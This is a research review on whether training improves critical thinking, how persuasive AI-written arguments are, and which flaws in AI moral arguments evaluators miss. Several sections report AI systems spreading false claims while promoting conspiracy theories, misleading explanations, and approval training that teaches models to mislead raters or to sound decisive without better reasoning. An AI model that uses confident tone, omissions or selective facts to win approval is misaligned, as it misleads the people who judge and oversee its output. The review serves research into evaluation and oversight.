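Critical-thinking courses deal mostly with arguments in ordinary language. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of such teaching and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations, which means the average trained student does better than about 62% of untrained students. The results varied a lot between studies. Teaching worked better when students discussed the material with others, worked on realistic problems and had a mentor.

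The design of a study affects how well the teaching seems to work. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) breaks down the same data by study design. Studies that tested one group before and after a course, with no comparison group, found an average gain of 0.39, while experiments with random assignment found 0.30. Students who take the same sort of test twice may do better the second time even without the course.

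This matters even more for claims about university as a whole. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016), a meta-analysis, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially during a normal degree, but that college-wide efforts to teach it do not necessarily add to the long-term gains. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that most studies on the question have no control group, so students may have improved just because they got older. A developer who hires graduates may get better thinkers, though not necessarily because of the degree.

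One promising method is argument mapping, in which students draw an argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Van Gelder (2015), a proponent of the method, reviews the evidence for it in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*. Drawing the map makes students write down premises that the author left out. Someone who maps "Vaccinating children is wrong because it hurts them" has to add the only premise that connects the reason to the conclusion, which is that whatever hurts a child is wrong.

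Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week university seminar built on this method. Each week the students mapped passages from philosophy papers and got individual feedback. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those questions ask, among other things, what an argument assumes or where it goes wrong, so the result is directly relevant to finding flaws in ordinary prose. Markers who did not know which students had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher scores. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the seminar students may have been more motivated. Twelve weeks of individual feedback would also be expensive for thousands of raters.

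Studying statistics may help people spot weak evidence more than studying logic does. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that teaching people abstract statistical rules, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones, changed how they reasoned about many everyday subjects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared postgraduate students in four subjects. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning and their ability to notice that a result might have another cause. Training in chemistry did not, probably because chemists can usually control their experiments and seldom have to ask whether the groups they are comparing differed to begin with.

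The Nijmegen students who overlooked the effect of the new tutorials on grades lacked this second skill. A short course on alternative causes might have helped them more than a term of formal logic, though nobody tested that.

### Short explanations and how long they last

Researchers have also tried explaining a single common mistake in a few minutes. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) did this with the bat-and-ball puzzle, showing people why the ball costs 5 cents and giving them practice problems. People answered twice, first under time pressure while keeping something else in memory, and then with time to think. After the training, many gave the right answer immediately, so the training seems to have improved their intuition and not just taught them to check their answers.

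The improvement can last. In *Boosting debiasing*, most people solved such problems after one session, nearly everyone did after a second session within a week, and the gains were still there two months later. The explanation seems to matter. *Adieu Bias* cites evidence that telling people whether their answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle were right doesn't improve accuracy on average, because they still don't know how to reach the correct one. However, in *Evaluative feedback can improve deductive reasoning*, Khemlani and Moore found that this kind of feedback did help with logic problems. Perhaps people can work out what went wrong in some tasks but not in others.

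This training may not make people better judges of arguments. People who do well on the bat-and-ball puzzle are somewhat better at noticing fallacies, but a good score only indicates a general tendency to check one's reasoning. Teaching someone the answer raises their score without necessarily changing that tendency.

The effects of training that covers many biases at once have lasted less well. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught people about ten biases, including the sunk cost fallacy, by having them compare situations with the same underlying mistake. They tested 154 people before and four weeks after the training. According to the review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a combined score for four statistical biases had improved, but no single bias showed a significant change.

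The best evidence of transfer comes from a field study by Sellier and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2019) reproduces in *training to reduce cognitive biases*. They gave 290 graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports a favoured idea. The students also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was a test. Some happened to be trained before the case and others after it. Those trained before it were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed their initial hypothesis.

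This result is encouraging because trained people often fail to use what they have learned unless they are reminded. Evaluators have an advantage, since judging arguments is their job and their instructions can include a reminder every time. But the trainers knew in advance which answer to the business case was better, and they could not know this for a contested moral question.

### More discerning or only more suspicious

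A course can make people reject more arguments without making them better at judging them. If the course turned Reader A from the opening section into Reader B, it would appear very successful on a test made up entirely of fallacies.

Attridge and Inglis found that a year of A-level mathematics changed how English students judged "if… then" arguments, while a year of literature did not. The mathematics students moved mainly towards accepting only the simplest valid form and rejecting everything else, including a second valid form, such as "If it is a dog, it is an animal. It is not an animal. So it is not a dog." Someone who followed this pattern perfectly would get 24 of the 32 test questions right, compared with 16 for someone who accepted everything. Moving towards this pattern is progress, but it also means rejecting some valid arguments.

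Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques, such as false dilemmas, so that they will recognise them later. Several of the best-known versions are online games about fake news. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments on these games with signal detection methods and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any news false. A 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 inoculation experiments, found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable items without making them more distrustful overall. The meta-analysis deserves more weight because it is larger, but both studies deal with news, and their results may not carry over to arguments, which are much longer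 than headlines.

Teaching people a list of fallacies may lead them to reject good evidence. For example, a trainee who learns that appeals to authority are fallacious may start rejecting a toxicologist's opinion about a pesticide.

None of the courses and experiments described here trained people on moral arguments written by AI. A fair trial would assign evaluators to training at random, then test them on both good and faulty arguments, including some of each with conclusions they liked and some with conclusions they didn't. It would also test them again some weeks later. Without such a trial, a developer could easily pay for training that only makes evaluators more critical of all arguments, good or faulty.

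### Philosophers

Professional philosophers have had more training in judging moral arguments than anyone else, so they indicate how much training could achieve at best. Philosophy graduates do very well on reasoning tests, but clever and argumentative students may be more likely to choose philosophy. In 2025, Prinzing and Vazquez tried to separate the effect of studying philosophy from differences in who chooses it, using data on more than 600,000 American graduates. Students who chose philosophy started out ahead. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found that philosophy graduates scored higher than others on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and on questions about habits such as considering other points of view.

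This is the best evidence so far that studying philosophy improves reasoning, rather than just attracting good reasoners. But it does not come from an experiment, so students with the same entrance scores may still differ in how much they enjoy analysing arguments. Graduates who sit admission tests for law school or postgraduate study are also not typical of everyone in their subject. The habits were self-reported by people whose subject teaches them to admire open-mindedness.

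Philosophers' training seems to protect their moral judgments much less from irrelevant influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who later ran the contest for arguments about charity, tested this in 2012 with pairs of moral dilemmas. One dilemma might involve pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and the other diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read about the push. The order of the cases has no bearing on which act is wrong, but it affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers then endorsed.

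A second study, in 2015, tested ways to reduce the effect. Making philosophers wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not help. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, said they had a stable opinion about it, or claimed expertise on it were just as susceptible.

These experiments asked for judgments about cases, not arguments, and philosophers may well be much better than others at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. But a sound moral argument also needs true premises, and the principles that philosophers endorsed depended partly on which example they read first. An author could therefore make a doubtful principle look better, even to an expert, by opening with a well-chosen example. A developer who used ethicists as evaluators could at least measure this effect by giving half of them the examples in the opposite order and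 comparing the two groups' verdicts.

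## How AI-written arguments fare on persuasiveness and on soundness

More and more of the arguments that evaluators judge will come from AI systems. There is good evidence that people find these arguments convincing and change their minds after reading them. There is much less evidence about whether the arguments are sound, partly because soundness is harder to measure.

### Two rankings of the same debaters

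Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to compare how persuasive debaters seem with how well they argue. They ran 192 text debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), some of which had extra software for planning replies or looking up arguments. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate without a loser counted as a draw.

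The researchers then showed people pairs of short excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker had the more persuasive arguments. They collected 9,702 judgments. The nine AI versions took the top nine places for persuasiveness. In the ranking based on wins and losses, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The AI version that readers found most persuasive came 13th in that ranking, and the student they found least persuasive came 10th.

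The formal ranking doesn't measure soundness, so it doesn't show that the students were right and the AI versions only persuasive. The rules never test whether a premise is true, and a stubborn debater with bad arguments can avoid losing by refusing to concede. Each AI also judged for itself whether it had conceded. Getting an opponent to concede is arguably just another kind of persuasion, so the study may mainly show that the debaters who impress spectators are often not the ones who win over their opponents.

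Even the gap between the rankings is uncertain, because all the debates were on one topic, each student took part in only a few, and Robinson and colleagues did no significance tests. The two rankings put about 62% of pairs of debaters in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. Readers' preference for the AI excerpts is better supported, since raters of different ages and politics produced much the same ranking.

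### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in belief. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

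The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much more people agreed with the policy after each kind of conversation than people in the control group did.

| Persuader | Difference from control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
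| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

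A fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

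Slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Other explanations had less support, though. The AI used fewer words that stress certainty than people did, which is evidence against the idea that it persuaded simply by sounding confident, although it also hedged less. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

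More claims might persuade better for several reasons. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. A long list could also work as a cue, as in Chaiken's experiment. The data can't separate these possibilities.

### Whether facts persuade because they are good reasons

In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), Tom Stafford argues that results like these are good news for human rationality. He was writing about two earlier studies, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) by some of the same researchers, which found that telling a model to give facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use moral reframing or other techniques from psychology. He thinks AI persuades the way people always have, by giving reasons, and that models that lie will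 lose the trust that makes them persuasive.

This is a fair reading of what people respond to, but it assumes the facts are true. Stafford acknowledges that in the 2025 study the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, although inaccuracy itself did not seem to make them more persuasive. In the later experiments, people could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = .05). False claims were also associated with changes of belief about as strongly as true ones. The fact-checking was automated and the researchers did not vary accuracy at random, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

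People therefore seem to respond to claims that would be good reasons if they were true. This is a form of rationality, and a Bayesian listener who trusted the speaker would do the same, but it depends on the speaker's premises being true.

Stafford's prediction that people will stop trusting unreliable models may prove right in the long run, but people would first have to notice the errors. Noticing them may not be enough, since in the study by Jones and colleagues, most of the students with a consistently wrong assistant kept following it.

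### Arguments for conspiracy theories

If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, it should be easier for an AI to talk them out of a false belief than into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

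Those experiments all used GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the AI's factual claims that were clearly false.

| Version of the AI | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
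| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised people's belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. People also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment). They had chosen theories they found fairly plausible, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was partly telling them what they already suspected.

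Telling the AI to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead. But the instruction also made the AI less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. This partly supports Stafford, because a false conclusion is harder to defend with true claims. However, the instruction protected people by restricting what the AI said, without making them more careful in judging its arguments.

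The protection was also incomplete. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The AI could still mislead people with true claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. A fact-checker who looked at the claims one by one would find nothing wrong.

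In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points after hearing arguments against their theory, compared with 7% after hearing arguments for it. When the AI afterwards corrected its own false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In a fourth experiment, newer models were told to argue for the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and lowered belief by 14 points, while the other three models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised it by 16 to 23 points.

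Telling an AI to be accurate would presumably improve the factual premises of its moral arguments too, but not necessarily the moral ones.

### Ratings of AI moral answers

People often rate moral answers written by AI above those written by people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and the other was one of the best from a class of 68 philosophy students. The researchers didn't mention AI until people had finished rating the explanations, and only seven people guessed it was involved.

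On average, people agreed with the AI's explanation in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student's, and found the AI's more intelligent in about three more. They also rated it as more rational, fair and trustworthy, but not as more compassionate. The AI's explanations averaged 405 characters and the student's 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the AI's advantage to its style. That seems plausible, because people accept that armed robbery is wrong without needing an argument. The ratings probably reflect how well each text explained a familiar judgment more than how well it reasoned.

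*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the AI's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

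"Correct" here means that the raters thought the advice was correct. The dilemmas had no answer key, and someone who disagrees with Appiah's conclusion is likely to rate his advice lower. The study is good evidence that people like AI moral advice, but it can't show that the advice is better than Appiah's.

### Moral advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

A rating also doesn't show whether the reasons changed anyone's mind. People might be convinced by the reasons in moral advice, or they might defer to it, adopting a view because the adviser recommended it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies in Britain to find out which happens. The studies used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which a person has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. People answered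 on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas, all of it written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice answered roughly 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a philosopher made no difference. People rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39. The altruistic advice may have been better, but the size of the gap suggests that the ratings depended heavily on the conclusion.

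In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. For half of them, the chatbot gave useless answers. For example, it told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated the useless chatbot's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful one's. Both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma and changed people's answers by similar amounts. The chatbot's record therefore didn't seem to matter, but people could have been either responding to the reasons in its advice or deferring to advice that looked sensible.

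The third study separated these possibilities. Its 663 participants answered a dilemma, used the helpful version of the chatbot, which recommended the selfish option, and then answered again. The researchers varied only what came after the recommendation. Some participants read good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read a neutral summary of the dilemma that was about as long. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for only $200.

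| What followed the recommendation | Average movement towards the selfish option |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points |
| No reasons | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | −7 points |

Landes and colleagues report the first figure only as part of an average with the second (8.4 points), which implies that the first was about 10. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not significant. People who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they didn't move significantly further. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. They also cite Krügel and colleagues, who similarly found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma did not make the advice more persuasive.

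The third study is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it first appears. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 points for the difference between good reasons and no reasons. Good reasons might therefore have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The "no reasons" text also repeated both prices, so people in that group could easily have worked out the main reason for selling online, the extra $100, for themselves.

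This may also explain why reasons seemed to matter so little here, while the number of claims mattered so much in the political conversations. Most people don't know many facts about a government policy, so a persuader can tell them something new. Someone reading the laptop dilemma already has all the facts and only has to decide how much a promise matters. If this explanation is right, information should matter more to AI persuasion when a moral question depends on unfamiliar facts, as with a pesticide ban, than when it depends on a conflict between familiar values.

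The absurd reasons had a large and statistically clear effect, but the researchers had not predicted that people would move away from the recommendation, so the result needs replicating. Its meaning is also limited because talk of sentient laptops suggests that the chatbot is broken, which is a good reason to ignore it. No group read advice that sounded sensible but contained a real flaw, so the study can't show how bad a reason has to be before people notice.

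### How the measure changes the result

People may care about an adviser's reasons even if those reasons don't change their minds. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to find out the values of 121 people, then asked them which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that fitted the person's values but gave other reasons for it. The second reasoned from the person's values but recommended the other option, and the third matched on both. The second was the most popular, with 40% of choices.

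This partly goes against the idea that people only want a recommendation. But people can choose an adviser without being persuaded by it, and some may have wanted to hear the other side. Preferences also shifted towards the adviser that matched on both when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks. In 38% of cases, people would not let any of the advisers act on their behalf.

The conspiracy experiments found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in support of them by about 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by less than 9 points with every model, which was not a significant increase. People seem to be more careful about what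 they repeat in public than about what they believe, so measuring only sharing would have made the AI look much less dangerous.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The title of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that effects on moral judgments may last longer. In that experiment, a chatbot tried to push people's ratings of immoral acts away from their first answers.

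Developers often test persuasiveness without human readers, such as by having one model try to persuade another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of .25 between the eight reliable tests, partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another, so a developer who reported only one test could have presented it as either the most or the least persuasive model.

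## Which flaws in AI moral arguments evaluators are likely to miss

Ranking models by how much they persuade can't show which faults get past the people who judge their arguments. The findings on cues do allow a forecast, in four steps:

1. People who evaluate moral arguments don't find out whether their verdicts were right.
2. People who don't find out whether they were right rely more on cues.
3. An AI system can give an argument these cues whether or not the argument is sound.
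4. So evaluators will tend to approve arguments whose flaws the cues hide.

Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments that had nothing to do with ethics, so each step needs checking.

### Whether evaluators get feedback

The first premise follows because contested moral claims have no answer key. The best objection is that moral arguments also contain factual claims and logic, which a developer can check. The developer could then tell evaluators which errors they missed. Evaluators could also compare their judgments, and a colleague's disagreement might lead them to reread the text.

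The assumption therefore holds fully only for an argument's moral premises. Comparing evaluators' judgments helps less with those, because a disagreement doesn't show who is right.

### Whether people then rely on cues

The second premise rests mostly on non-moral experiments, such as the weight-guessing study by Sah and colleagues. One objection is that readers who can examine an argument's reasons may need cues less.

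This objection has some support. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate headlines or trivia statements as true or false before and after an AI commented on them. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. But people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the AI's verdict (p = .02). They noticed something about the logic, although nobody gave them the right answers during the task. The explanations came from GPT-3, a very old model, and were only a sentence or two long, which makes a gap in the logic easier to see.

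In the most direct evidence from moral material, fewer people reported an error in an AI's reasoning when it was worded confidently. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI-written explanation each, which argued that the behaviour in a short scenario with a picture was or wasn't acceptable. The wording was hedged, neutral or confident, and people were asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. With hedged wording 50% reported an error, compared with 47% for neutral and 41% for confident wording. How far people agreed with the AI's judgement hardly changed.

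These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, since they average 46%, well below the 58% of people who found an error in the flawed explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at finding them. Either way, an evaluator would report fewer faults.

### Whether AI systems can supply the cues

An AI system can easily write in an assured tone or open with a touching story. It is less clear whether training pushes models towards such cues without improving their reasoning. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive answers, and that an answer's assertiveness distorted how they marked its errors. The study varied assertiveness deliberately, so it is better evidence than a general impression that raters like confidence.

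De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested the idea on moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used logic software to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. A small language model then wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. Its judgements were fairly close to people's. On pairs of human-written arguments where its verdict didn't depend on which argument came first, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time.

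Training made the model sound more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often (by about one standard deviation) and "because" less often. On everyday advice questions, evasive answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its moral judgement didn't improve by the measures the researchers used. It still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever party that was, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

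This supports the third premise, with limits. The model was small, it judged its own work, and no person rated its arguments after training. It also used "may" and "might" more often, so its new style wasn't simply more certain.

Developers can reward soundness directly where an answer key exists. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), an early experiment on approval training, included a version in which the model earned a reward only for correct answers. That model gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, its explanations were often too unconvincing for evaluators to decide whether the answer was right. Contested moral premises have no answer key, so developers have little with which to counter evaluators' preferences.

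### What readers find when researchers plant flaws

The conclusion doesn't follow for every flaw, because a cue can accompany a flaw without hiding it. To find out which flaws readers notice, Park and colleagues planted flaws in their moral explanations, which were otherwise in order. They removed an important premise or step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. The table also gives d′, calculated from the percentages by counting errors reported in unaltered explanations as false alarms.

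| Explanation | People who reported an error | d′ | Agreement with the AI's judgement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | – | 4.21 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 |

People were about half as good at detecting omissions as at detecting the other two flaws. Those who missed a flaw of any kind agreed with the AI about as much as people who had read an unaltered explanation (4.08), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.30). Noticing a flaw may not have caused the lower agreement, because people who disliked the judgement may have looked harder for a fault.

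The figure for omissions could be too low, because readers who noticed a gap may not have called it a "factual or logical error", and some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. It could also be too high, because the question prompted everyone to look for errors, whereas evaluators often only say which argument they prefer.

AI checkers also have trouble with omissions. Six models found 30% to 68% of the omissions in the same explanations, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93 of the errors, and all seven they missed were omissions.

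How well evaluators find omissions depends heavily on their instructions, at least when the evaluators are models. In a further test by Park and colleagues, a model found 31% of omissions when given a general request to look for errors, and 79% when given a list of error types. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of the unaltered explanations. A prompt that asked specifically about missing premises found 90% of omissions but raised false alarms to 50%. The d′ values were 0.35 for the general request, 1.65 for the list and 1.28 for the question about missing premises. The list therefore made the model better at telling flawed explanations from unaltered ones, while the narrower question, compared with the list, mostly made it more likely to report a flaw. Developers could easily try such a list with human evaluators.

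The way an AI lays out its reasoning can also hide errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in AI solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems and showed them to 50 students and others at their university. When the AI reasoned in plain steps, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When it first set out a plan and then followed it, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. About as many people preferred the plan (13) as the plain steps (11), although they judged the solutions much more accurately with the plain steps. The sample was small and the problems weren't moral.

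Evaluators may also notice a flaw without changing their judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

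### What people check in AI answers

Evaluators may be more careful than ordinary users, since checking is their job, but users' habits show what people look at without being told to. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages that followed them. In about three-quarters of cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be right or wrong. According to an AI classifier, 28.7% of these replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The other users carried on, though some may have checked elsewhere.

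A detector found phrases that appeal to outside authority, such as "research shows", in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. About two-thirds of the detections were right, so about 21% of the answers were correctly flagged, still far more than the share with a source to inspect. Users were slightly more likely to ask for support after a hedged answer.

Biswas and Lin looked at the tenth of longer conversations with the most objections, in which users questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of those about writing. Perhaps users have a more obvious reason to complain about a program that won't run than about a weak paragraph. If so, moral arguments should resemble writing more than programming, but the study had no separate category for them.

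People differ widely in how often they check what an AI tells them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources other than the AI on all six of their questions, and 63 did so on none. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. These methods help more with checking facts than with judging moral premises.

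People often skip even easy checks. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any system tested, and were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.03) between using a verification tactic and answering correctly, but with only 22 participants and 88 searches, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

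### Six flaws that may escape

The table applies these findings, and those on belief bias, reframing and stories, to six flaws. The strength column shows how strong the evidence is that evaluators of *moral* arguments will miss each flaw.

| Flaw | Finding that predicts it | Did the experiments use moral material? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted consideration | People reported 39% of omissions, against 66% to 69% of contradictions and invented details (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Moderate to strong |
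| An invalid step to a welcome conclusion | Students accepted 56% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 37% of those with unbelievable ones | Not for validity, but people also rate moral and political arguments higher when they agree with them | Moderate |
| A contested premise stated with assurance | Confident advisers had more influence when people never learned the answers, and confident wording reduced reports of errors | Partly | Moderate |
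| An unrepresentative story | Absorbed readers marked fewer false notes in a story and agreed more with what it suggested | Partly, since one belief was about the freedom of psychiatric patients | Weak to moderate |
| A premise tailored to the reader's values | Reframed arguments sometimes persuade better, but several larger studies found little benefit | Yes, but none varied soundness | Weak |
| A word that shifts meaning across a long text | Easy reading slightly increases belief in single statements | No | Weak |

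The prediction that evaluators will miss omissions is the safest because its evidence comes from people looking for faults in moral explanations. But it rests mainly on one study, which used short texts with pictures.

The prediction that evaluators will miss shifts in a word's meaning is mostly a guess. Catching a shift seems hard because the reader has to compare uses of the word that may be pages apart. But noticing a contradiction also means comparing two passages, and most people managed that when the text was short. They might do worse on very long texts, which AI systems can write, but the experiments didn't test the effect of length.

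Some evaluators will do worse than the table suggests. Those who think a person wrote the argument may overlook more fallacies, as Nahar and colleagues found with comments on news stories.

### Flaws that readers will probably catch, and good arguments they may reject

Evaluators are probably much better at spotting obvious nonsense. In the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, absurd reasons pushed people away from the AI's recommendation. Contradictions and invented details are also fairly easy to spot, though about a third of readers missed them even after the researchers asked about errors.

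Errors on the way to an unwelcome conclusion are likelier to come to light too, because belief bias makes readers stricter with such arguments.

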